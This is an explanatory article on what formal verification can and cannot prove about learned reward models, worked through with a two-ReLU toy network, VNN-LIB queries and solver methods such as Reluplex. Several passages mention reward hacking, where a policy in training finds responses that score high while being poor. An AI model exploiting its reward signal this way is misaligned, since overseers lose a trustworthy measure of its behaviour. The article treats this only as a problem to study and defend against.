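# Formal verification of safety properties for learned reward models: what can be proved and what cannot

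## Reward models and what a proof about one establishes

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its scores to train the AI system that people will talk to. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set. It can establish, for example, whether a reward model scores any response in that set with a serious violation above 0.5, but not whether the scores are correct.

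*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues for learning a reward first and then training an agent to maximise it. It argues that many real tasks have no scoring rule, and that people can often judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it. Separating the objective from the behaviour also means that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. The paper lists formal verification among five ways to build trust in the resulting agent, alongside design choices, testing, interpretability and theoretical guarantees.

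If a program can check the answer to a task, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, its result can serve as the score, and no learned reward model is needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, recommends such programs wherever they exist, because they take little compute, give the same score every time and have fewer loopholes to exploit. Learned reward models are still used for questions like "is this response helpful?", which no program can decide.

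### Training a reward model and training against it

The raw material is comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses and picks the better one. To turn these choices into a score, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it in this form, with y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one:

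P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the average of the following loss small over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13.

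This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would fit the data equally well. A proved bound such as "never above 2" therefore describes one particular network, and a network with a different bound could fit the same human preferences just as well. The loss also includes only the pairs in the dataset, so it doesn't directly constrain the scores of other text, and a policy will produce a great deal of such text during training.

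As for the network itself, developers usually start from a language model. Its transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, commonly the internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A linear head then reduces the list to one score:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y) + b

Here φ(x, y) is the list of features from the transformer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The head is trivial to analyse, and nearly all the difficulty of verification comes from φ.

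A much smaller network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs between 0 and 1: h, the helpfulness of a response, and v, the severity of any violation in it. Its score is

r = 2·ReLU(h − v) + ReLU(h + v − 1)

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The shape is that of the real thing in miniature, with two ReLU units as the features and a linear head with weights 2 and 1. Four inputs show how it behaves.

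| h | v | 2·ReLU(h − v) | ReLU(h + v − 1) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The helpful, clean response gets the top score, as it should. But at helpfulness 0.8, increasing the violation's severity from 0.8 to 1 raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8. The response with the worst possible violation then ties with a moderately helpful response that is almost clean. Under Bradley-Terry, equal scores mean a predicted even split among annotators. Training could easily leave a fault like this in place if the data includes few comparisons among severe violations.

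*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used procedure in which the policy, meaning the AI system in training, writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The update then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. For the four responses in the table, the average is 1.05, so the differences from the average are +0.95, −0.45, −0.25 and −0.25. The update favours the clean, helpful response, but it discourages the violation of severity 1 less than the violation of severity 0.8.

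In full, the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy π has drifted from a reference policy π_ref, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model had its training. It doesn't remove the incentive to find responses whose score is high and whose true reward is low, the failure known as reward hacking.

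### The verification query

The most ambitious proof about a program shows that it computes exactly the function its designers intended. Alan Turing gave such a proof in 1949 for a routine that computes factorials. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls such proofs unrealistic for deep learning, because nobody can write down a mathematical definition of recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi. A proof that a reward model's score equals the true reward would likewise need a formula for the true reward, and a developer who had that formula would have no reason to train a network.

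The claims that can still be proved are narrower. A verification query specifies a set of inputs (the precondition) and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set (the postcondition). A verifier returns one of three answers, and all three are possible in the running example.

A verifier can prove that r ≥ 0 for every h and v between 0 and 1, since neither term can be negative. If the property is that r ≤ 0.5 whenever v ≥ 0.8, the verifier can return the counterexample h = 0.8, v = 0.8, where r is 0.6. It is also true that r ≤ 2 everywhere, but a verifier that bounds the two terms separately finds that one can reach 2 and the other 1. It can then conclude only that r ≤ 3, so it has to answer "unknown".

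A query can also involve several inputs. The property "for any fixed h, a larger v never gives a larger r" compares two runs of the same network, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs, such as (0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 1).

Verifiers often return "unknown" on networks of any size. Exact methods for ReLU networks split the problem into cases, and Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, note that choosing splits poorly can produce exponentially many of them, so the verifier may run out of time. Verifiers can instead replace each ReLU with a simpler approximation, which is faster but less precise. Afzal (2026), in *From Counterexamples to Confidence*, notes that the problem is NP-complete, that its difficulty grows exponentially with the number of non-linear units, and that approximating those units makes the verification incomplete.

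A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property it accepts. The verifier that bounded the two terms separately was sound but incomplete. One that checks all four on-off combinations of the two ReLUs would be complete for the queries above, because r is a linear formula in each combination. Soundness matters more for safety work, because a false "proved" may lead someone to rely on a network that fails, while an "unknown" wastes effort. Wrongly reporting a property as false is easier to catch, since anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it.

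The value of a proof also depends on the size of the input set it covers. A local property concerns the neighbourhood of one chosen input. For instance, if h and v each stay within 0.05 of (0.5, 0.1), then r stays between 0.6 and 1, but this gives no information about r at (0.8, 1). A global property covers the entire input space, as the requirement about larger v does. *SMiLE* (2025) is a method for building global properties into networks. It targets them because most existing methods handle only specific constraints or local properties, or do not give a full guarantee. Checking a global property is not necessarily harder than checking a local one. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking whether an arbitrary trained network is monotone (its output never moves the wrong way as a chosen input rises) has the same computational complexity as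 certifying robustness.

Testing, by contrast, covers only the inputs that someone tries. For example, the requirement r ≤ 1.99 is false because r is 2 at (1, 0), but the inputs that violate it fill only about one part in 53,000 of the square, so 10,000 random tests would miss all of them roughly five times in six. With two inputs, a tester could find the violation by checking the square's four corners, but a box in 4,000 dimensions has 2^4000 corners, which is too many to check.

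Even a global proof applies only to the function it is about. In the running example, another component must read the response and supply h and v. If that component assigns v = 0 to a response full of violations, every theorem about r is still true, but none of them prevents r from scoring the response as if it had no violations.

### Neighbouring subjects with similar names

Verifying a policy means proving something about the system that acts. Albarghouthi's examples include a robot controller that must never choose "right" when an obstacle stands to its right, and a collision-avoidance network for aircraft. The aircraft network picks the action with the lowest score, and one property requires the score for "do nothing" to stay below 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and both aircraft's speeds lie in given ranges. Verifying a reward model uses much the same tools, but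 a theorem about a reward model does not become a theorem about the policy trained on it.

Certifying a return means bounding how much reward a policy will collect. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) computes a lower bound on a policy's average total reward when an adversary tampers with its observations within a fixed budget. The method adds random noise to the observations and runs the policy many times to calculate the bound. It takes the reward function as given, so if that function were learned and faulty, the certificate would put a lower bound on the wrong quantity.

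A proof checker can also provide the reward during training. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a language model learns to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and the reward is based on the verifier's result. The proofs are about the model's output, and there is no learned reward model to verify. The scheme can still go wrong because it gives partial credit to code that builds but does not verify. The paper warns that a rising average reward can reflect exploitation of the scoring as well as real successes.

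Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning. *VeriBound* (2026) studies process reward models trained with the help of formal verification tools. It gives statistical bounds on how well these models generalize to new tasks, but it does not verify the reward model itself.

### Published work so far

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a complete verification, from text to score, of a reward model trained on human preferences. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found that learned rewards sometimes depend on surprising information and called for techniques to verify that those rewards reflect what users prefer. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) sought efficient tests of whether an agent's values match a person's, which differ from a proof about a network's outputs over a set of inputs.

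*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises a classic theorem of decision theory in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and claims machine-checked guarantees for reward models. Its reward model is an abstract utility function on a finite set of outcomes, not a trained network. The central claim is that a model fitted to adequate data has rational preferences, but the code states this as an axiom, so Lean assumes it without checking a proof. The data count as having adequate coverage if the dataset is not empty. Preferences count as rational if they are complete and transitive, which is true of any ranking by expected utility, however bad the utilities are.

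For each response in a group, Ono and colleagues compute how far the weights of a preference-trained reward model's head would have to move before the policy update for that response changed direction, and they prove that this distance is exact. In the running example, the weights 2 and 1 would have to move a distance of about 0.44 to flip the update for the response at (0.8, 1), and about 1.29 for the one at (1, 0). Their training method gives less influence to responses that flip easily. The proof covers only changes to the head for responses already sampled, with the features held fixed, so it does not establish how the model scores any other input.

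Researchers in control engineering have verified a learned network similar in role to a reward model. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) trains a network to identify the safe states of a system, searches for counterexamples, retrains on them, and repeats until a solver proves that none remain. Control theory supplies exact conditions to prove (a system that starts in the safe set must stay there), whereas human preferences have no exact specification.

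The most closely related work is a study of guardrail classifiers, the filters that flag harmful text for deployed language models. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) argue that attacking a filter by hand shows only "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". Their classifiers have the same structure as a reward model, a transformer followed by a linear head, with a squashing function added at the end. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each of three classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and collected the features just before the head. They then drew boxes around these points and checked whether the classifier would label everything inside a box as harmful. Because the head is linear, they could find the worst point in a box exactly, by taking the lower limit of each feature with a positive weight and the upper limit of each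 feature with a negative one.

Every box on all three classifiers contained a counterexample. This result is weaker than it sounds, because some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes already scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A box drawn around them was bound to fail, and running the classifier on those texts would have exposed the fault. There is also no way to turn a counterexample found among the features back into a sentence. The same arithmetic would apply directly to the head of a reward model and give its exact lowest score over any box of features. The proof would not cover the transformer that produces those features, and Kezins and colleagues list an end-to-end analysis as an open problem.

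## Turning a safety requirement into a property of a network

A developer might require that "a response with a serious violation should never score well", but a verifier accepts only a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The developer must therefore translate the requirement into that form before proving anything about the reward model. How much of the requirement the translation preserves depends on how many evaluations of the network it involves and on whether anyone can define the inputs it covers.

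### Requirements by logical form

| Requirement | Formula | Can a verifier take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stay within a range | for all x in S: a ≤ r(x) ≤ b | Yes, with one copy of the network |
| Monotonicity | for all x, x′ in S: if x′ differs from x only in having a larger v, then r(x′) ≤ r(x) | Yes, with two copies |
| A outranks B by a margin m | for all x in A and y in B: r(x) ≥ r(y) + m | Yes, with two copies |
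| Harmful responses score lower | for all prompts p, harmful y and harmless y′: r(p, y) < r(p, y′) | No, because "harmful" has no definition |

A range condition concerns one evaluation at a time. Engineers already write such conditions for other networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Collins Aerospace in which a network estimates an aircraft component's remaining useful life. The estimate must lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

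Monotonicity and ranking properties compare two runs of a network. To check them, a verifier can place two copies of the network side by side and treat their two inputs as one longer input. The competition also includes such cases, for example networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return and must give a larger estimate for a larger input.

If the choice of x does not restrict the choice of y, a ranking can be checked with two separate range queries, one for the lowest score in A and one for the highest score in B. This shortcut can fail when the two responses have to share something, such as a prompt. In the running example, suppose A contains the nearly clean responses (h at least 0.5, v at most 0.1) and B the serious violations (h at least 0.5, v at least 0.8). The lowest score in A is 0.8, at (0.5, 0.1), and the highest in B is 1.2, at (1, 0.8), so A does not outrank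 B. But if the two responses must be equally helpful, the nearly clean one always scores at least 0.3 higher. Including that condition requires a single query that covers both evaluations.

The requirement about harmful responses has almost the same formula as an ordinary ranking. But it lacks a definition of "harmful" that a program could apply to new responses, so a verifier has no defined set of responses to search.

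### Input sets for text

Even a well-defined set of texts is hard to give to a verifier, because it can be too large to check one text at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100 = 10^500 sequences of exactly 100 tokens. A computer that had scored a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10^27. Much smaller sets can still be too large. If each token in one 100-token response can either stay the same or change to a single synonym, there are 2^100 possible texts, or about 10^30.

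Verifiers avoid this problem by working with continuous regions. Language systems turn text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A verifier can reason at once about every embedding in a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each number. But the box does not match the intended set of texts, a problem that Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call the "embedding gap" in *NLP Verification*.

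Most points in a box don't correspond to any text, so a counterexample may not correspond to a real sentence. These points also make the property harder to prove, but a successful proof still holds for the real sentences inside the box. A paraphrase outside the box is a bigger problem, because the proof doesn't apply to it. It is worse still if the box contains a sentence with a different meaning, because the proof then guarantees that the network will treat that sentence wrongly.

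The safeNLP benchmark, which members of the same group built for the competition, shows what a property of text looks like in practice. It starts from sentences in two datasets: questions asking whether the user is talking to a robot, and medical queries. For each sentence, the group generated variants with typos, word-level edits and rephrasings by a chatbot called Vicuna. Another model, Sentence-BERT, supplied the embeddings, and each variant became a point with 30 coordinates. The smallest box around a sentence's variants is the input set, and the property is

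for all z with l_i ≤ z_i ≤ u_i (i = 1, …, 30): f_pos(z) > f_neg(z)

where l_i and u_i are the sides of the box, and f_pos and f_neg are the network's scores for "positive" (a robot question or a medical query) and "negative". The benchmark has 1,080 such properties, with 20 seconds allowed for each. There is one network per dataset, each with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, which comes to about 4,200 parameters. Sentence-BERT, with some 22 million parameters, stays outside the proof.

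A developer could apply the same method to a reward model's last layers by drawing a box around variants of a known harmful response and requiring every score inside the box to stay below a limit.

To measure how much such a proof would cover, Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 altered versions of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical queries, then counted how many fell inside the boxes. The table compares three ways of drawing the boxes, with results for robot questions first and medical queries second. The proofs use a verifier called ERAN on a network with ordinary training.

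| Boxes | Altered sentences inside | Boxes proved |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.005 of each sentence | 1.95% / 0.09% | 88.67% / 97.86% |
| Within 0.05 of each sentence | 38.47% / 28.49% | 0% / 5.00% |
| Around edited versions of each sentence | 47.67% / 28.74% | 1.80% / 50.09% |

The tiny boxes are easy to verify but contain almost none of the altered sentences, only 10 of 11,209 on the medical data. Boxes shaped by real edits are easier to verify and contain more altered sentences than cubes of similar volume. Training that targeted these edit-shaped boxes, combined with the complete verifier Marabou, raised the share verified to 45.12% for robot questions and 82.24% for medical queries.

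These coverage figures are probably too high. They count every box, whether or not a verifier proved anything about it. The altered sentences also came partly from the kinds of edit used to shape the boxes, so a paraphrase that a user writes from scratch may well be less likely to fall inside a box.

The variants may also not mean the same thing as the original. One robot question says that the user likes to chat to a human and asks "are you one?" Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which isn't about robots. If a box includes this sentence, a proof that the network gives everything in the box the same label guarantees that it will mislabel the sentence. Two annotators checked a sample of 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings from the robot dataset and judged that 20% and 24% no longer fitted their label. Across all 290 sentence pairs they examined, their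 agreement about labels was poor (an intraclass correlation of 0.29, where 1 is perfect).

Some of the earlier work that Casadio and colleagues survey puts a region around each word's embedding to cover the permitted substitutes. A single query can then cover all 2^100 combinations in the synonym example, and the proof applies to every layer after the word embeddings. However, such a region leaves out any paraphrase that reorders the sentence or changes its length. Substitution can also change the meaning. For example, swapping "good" for "best" may alter whether one sentence follows from another.

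### Writing the property down: VNN-LIB 2.0

A verifier needs two files, one for the network (usually in ONNX format) and one for the property. The competition has used the VNN-LIB language for properties since its second edition. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so comparing two runs required merging two copies of the network into a single file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) objects that merging stops a solver from sharing bounds between the copies. Merging also means that the network in the proof is not the file that people deploy.

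Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks. After an opening line with the version number, monotonicity in the running example looks like this, with h as input 0 and v as input 1:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (>= A[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= A[0] 1.0))
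(assert (>= A[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= C[1] 1.0))
(assert (== A[0] C[0]))
(assert (<= A[1] C[1]))
(assert (< B[0] D[0]))
```

The query describes a counterexample, which is a pair of equally helpful responses where the second has a violation at least as severe as the first's but scores higher. A solver either finds inputs that satisfy every assertion or shows that none exist, which proves the property. Here it could return the earlier pair, (0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 1).

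The `equal-to` line declares that f and g are the same model file. A similar keyword, `isomorphic-to`, is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a reward model before and after retraining. A developer could use it to check whether the new version ever scores a response more than 0.5 higher than the old version does. Queries can also refer to values inside a network, such as the features φ that feed a reward model's head, or combine a reward model with a completely different network. Each query also states its numeric type. In the example, `real` lets the solver ignore the rounding that happens when the network runs on a computer.

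Some requirements still can't be expressed as a query. The assertions contain no quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"), and the query as a whole only concerns whether suitable inputs exist. Take the requirement "for every prompt, some refusal scores above 1". A counterexample would be a prompt for which every possible refusal scores 1 or less, and confirming it would need a second search, over all refusals. If the refusals come from a fixed list of five, the query can instead declare five copies of the network and require all five scores to be 1 or less. "Harmful responses score lower on average" can't be expressed either, because an average depends on a whole distribution of inputs, not just a few. Nor can properties of a network's slope yet, as Roy and colleagues mention derivatives only as a proposed extension.

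Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 every benchmark in the competition's main track had a 2.0 version, and four benchmarks in the extended track existed only in 2.0. One of those four consists of 50 monotonicity properties for aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

### The argument from unspecifiable goals

A better language doesn't supply a definition of harm. Leike and colleagues based their case for reward modelling partly on the idea that some intentions may lack "a simple, crisp formalization" and may therefore have to be learned. This suggests an argument against the whole project of verifying reward models:

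1. Developers train a reward model because they cannot write a formula for the true reward.
2. A verifier can prove a property only if someone has written it as a formula.
3. The property that matters for safety is that the reward model agrees with the true reward.
4. A formula for that agreement would have to contain a formula for the true reward.
5. So nobody can write down the property that matters, and no verifier can prove it.

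Premises 2 and 4 are hard to avoid. Someone could define the true reward as "whatever careful annotators would choose", but a solver cannot compute with that phrase, and the safeNLP annotators show how much careful people can disagree even on a simple label. A program can use a dataset of past choices, but checking the network's agreement with it only means running the network on each item, which is ordinary testing.

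Premise 1 is stronger than what Leike and colleagues wrote, which was that some intentions may resist formalization. Their statement allows for a goal that can be defined only in part. The argument depends most on premise 3, under which complete agreement is the only property worth proving.

One reply is that developers can specify necessary conditions, meaning properties that the true reward must have whatever else is true of it. For example, adding the sentence "Experts have checked this answer" to a response should not raise its score much:

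for all prompts p and responses y in S: r(p, y + s) ≤ r(p, y) + 0.1

where s is the added sentence. A program can compute every term in this formula, and a violation would expose a real fault without anyone having to define a good answer. Someone still has to judge that the condition is necessary, though. If experts really had checked the answer, a higher score might be right.

Necessary conditions are much more useful for ruling out bad reward models than for confirming good ones. Replacing the running example with r = 1 − v gives a network whose score stays between 0 and 1, never rises as a violation gets worse, and is always higher for a clean response than for a serious violation. But this network ignores helpfulness, so an empty reply gets the top score. Adding a condition about helpfulness would rule it out, but other bad networks would still pass, and no list of necessary conditions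 is known to rule out all of them.

Many conditions that sound easy to specify also depend on quantities that nobody can compute exactly. In the running example, "a more severe violation never scores higher" is precise only because severity is a numerical input. If the model read text instead, severity would lack a formal definition, just as harm does.

The other reply accepts this and puts a fixed classifier in place of the definition. If c is a network that estimates how harmful a response is, the requirement becomes

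for all x in S: if c(x) ≥ 0.8, then r(x) ≤ 0

A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can express a property relating two networks by declaring both and giving them the same input. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach for language models. Its guarantees are relative to a fixed checking program because harmfulness has "no complete formal specification".

This moves the problem to the classifier, which is also a learned network and may be wrong. The move can still be worthwhile because the classifier has one narrow task, and developers can test it heavily and keep it fixed while they retrain the reward model many times. They can also lower the threshold so that it misses less, though this also forces low scores on some harmless responses.

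The reply fails when the classifier and the reward model make the same mistakes. In the running example, r ≤ 1.2 whenever v ≥ 0.8. Suppose the component that supplies v underestimates the severity of politely worded violations by 0.3, and the classifier relies on the same estimate. A polite response with h = 1 and a real severity of 0.8 then gets v = 0.5. The classifier doesn't flag it, the network scores it 1.5, and the theorem remains true. A classifier with its own accurate estimate of severity would flag the response, and the score of 1.5 would count as a counterexample. Two networks that share a base model or training data are more likely to share errors like this one, so a developer who wants this kind of proof to be meaningful should build the classifier from different data and, if possible, a different base model.

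## How a verifier proves or refutes a property

No response in the running example scores above 2, but a verifier that bounds the two terms of r separately can prove only that r ≤ 3. To prove a tighter bound, it must take into account that both ReLUs depend on the same h and v. Several methods do this, and the property "r ≤ 2 for every h and v between 0 and 1" is simple enough to work through by hand with each.

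Exact methods, which Albarghouthi calls constraint-based, translate the network into formulas and solve them. Approximate methods, which he calls abstraction-based, pass a simplified description of a whole set of inputs through the network at once. The best current verifiers combine the two.

The calculations use these names for the values inside the network:

```
a = h − v          b = h + v − 1      (inputs of the two ReLUs)
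p = ReLU(a)        q = ReLU(b)        (outputs of the two ReLUs)
r = 2p + q
```

### Linear constraints and case distinctions

As with a VNN-LIB query, the verifier looks for a counterexample, which here is any set of values that satisfies all of these constraints:

```
0 ≤ h ≤ 1,  0 ≤ v ≤ 1
a = h − v
b = h + v − 1
(a ≥ 0 and p = a)  or  (a ≤ 0 and p = 0)
(b ≥ 0 and q = b)  or  (b ≤ 0 and q = 0)
r = 2p + q
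r > 2
```

Without the two lines containing "or", this would be a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many variables. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, point out that every ReLU adds one such "or". Choosing one side of each "or" leaves a linear program, so two ReLUs give four linear programs.

| Case | Formula for r | Highest r in this case | Where |
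|---|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | 2(h − v) + (h + v − 1) = 3h − v − 1 | 2 | h = 1, v = 0 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | 2(h − v) | 2 | h = 1, v = 0 |
| a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0 | h + v − 1 | 1 | h = 1, v = 1 |
| a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | everywhere |

No case allows r > 2, so there is no counterexample and the property holds.

A network with n ReLUs can have 2^n cases, which is 1,024 for ten ReLUs and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied, accepts the constraints above directly, but a general-purpose one may have to check the cases one by one. In 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

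### Reluplex

That figure comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a solver built specifically for ReLU networks. The solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a value, keeps the equations true, and repeatedly adjusts variables that lie outside their limits. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if the repairs keep failing.

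Take the false property "r ≤ 0.5 whenever v ≥ 0.8". The solver needs an input with v ≥ 0.8 and a score above 0.5, and to keep the numbers simple, suppose it looks for a score of at least 0.6. The search could go like this:

1. The solver starts at h = 0, v = 0.8. Then a = −0.8, b = −0.2, and p, q and r are all 0. The score is too low.
2. It sets r to 0.6. Because r = 2p + q, something else has to change, so it raises q to 0.6.
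3. Now q is 0.6 while b is −0.2, so q no longer equals ReLU(b). The solver repairs this by raising b to 0.6.
4. Because b = h + v − 1, it raises h to 0.8. This makes a = 0, which agrees with p = 0.

Every constraint now holds, and the solver has found the counterexample (0.8, 0.8) without splitting. If it had instead raised p to 0.3 in step 2, a would also have had to be 0.3, but a can't exceed 0.2 when v is at least 0.8.

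In Katz and colleagues' implementation, the solver splits a ReLU after trying to repair it five times. Proving r ≤ 2 requires splitting because there is no solution for the repairs to reach, and the remaining constraints allow scores above 2 as long as p and q can differ from ReLU(a) and ReLU(b).

Two further techniques save a lot of work. The solver keeps deriving tighter limits for each variable from the equations. If these show that a ReLU's input can't be negative, or can't be positive, that ReLU needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. The solver also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight splits caused it, the solver can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

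### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft from the earlier example. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of over 2 GB, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. The developers replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. From five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), it computes a score for each of five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

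The first experiment compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks. All eight queries had solutions, and each solver had four hours per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second but timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

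The main experiment covered ten safety properties. These are six of them:

| Property | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower | 41 networks proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| No "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead (first version) | 42 networks proved | 7.8 hours |
| No "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead (second version) | 42 networks proved | 3.5 hours |
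| "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 network proved | 5.4 hours |
| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 network timed out | not given |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | counterexample in 1 network | 11.1 hours |

The property in the top row took about 1.5 million splits across the 41 networks, a minute fraction of 2^300. On average, the deepest chain of nested splits involved only 47 of the 300 ReLUs.

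The counterexample in the bottom row confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the team planned to retrain that network. A less expected result came from the requirement that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it settled. The networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, which the team judged acceptable. These counterexamples therefore showed a problem with the requirement, and developers of reward models can expect the same.

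These were landmark results, but Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so they were not fully rigorous proofs.

### Interval and linear bounds

Bound propagation avoids cases altogether. It computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed. The simplest version gives each value a lower and an upper limit:

```
a = h − v        lowest 0 − 1 = −1        highest 1 − 0 = 1
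b = h + v − 1    lowest 0 + 0 − 1 = −1    highest 1 + 1 − 1 = 1
p = ReLU(a)      lowest 0                 highest 1
q = ReLU(b)      lowest 0                 highest 1
r = 2p + q       lowest 0                 highest 2·1 + 1 = 3
```

This takes little more computation than running the network twice. The result is too high because the method keeps only the separate ranges of p and q, which don't show that no single response brings both to 1. In fact, p reaches 1 only at (1, 0) and q only at (1, 1).

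Linear bounds keep track of this by bounding each value with a formula in h and v instead of a fixed number. Suppose a ReLU's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Within that range, the ReLU's graph never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

For both ReLUs in the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. Substituting this for p and q gives

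```
r = 2p + q
  ≤ 2·(a + 1)/2 + (b + 1)/2
  = (h − v + 1) + (h + v)/2
  = 1.5h − 0.5v + 1
```

This is largest when h is 1 and v is 0, where it equals 2.5. The bound is better than 3 but still doesn't prove the property. The whole excess comes from q, because at that point the line gives p its exact value of 1 but allows q to be 0.5 when it is really 0.

If the linear head gave a ReLU a negative weight, an upper bound on r would need a lower bound on that ReLU. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, but some give much tighter bounds on r than others. To bound r from below in the example, α = 0 gives r ≥ 0, which is exact, while α = 1 gives r ≥ 3h − v − 1, which only shows that r ≥ −2. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, adjusts these slopes automatically to get the tightest bound it can.

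With more layers, the verifier carries the formulas forward from one layer to the next, and the error tends to grow. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) works through a small network in which one second-layer unit receives ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The paper's linear bounds give a maximum of 7. Plain intervals would give 8, and the true maximum is 6.

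A verifier can use other shapes for the set of possible values. Kwiatkowska and Zhang list intervals, zonotopes and polytopes in order of increasing precision. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. In the running example, a = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ and b = 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, so the description records that a and b depend on the same two unknowns.

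### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can express a ReLU exactly by means of a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. For the first ReLU in the example, the constraints are

```
p ≥ 0        p ≤ δ
p ≥ a        p ≤ a + 1 − δ
```

If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes p ≤ a. Combined with p ≥ a, this forces p to equal a, so p ≥ 0 means that a can't be negative. If δ = 0, the constraints p ≤ δ and p ≥ 0 force p to be 0, so p ≥ a means that a can't be positive. These are the two sides of the earlier "or". The second ReLU has the same constraints with its own switch, and the solver maximizes 2p + q.

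Solvers for such programs usually begin by letting the switches be fractions, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Adding the two constraints on the right gives 2p ≤ a + 1, or p ≤ (a + 1)/2. This is the same line as in the linear bounds, so the solver's first answer is also 2.5. The solver then forces the switches to be 0 or 1, which lowers the answer to 2.

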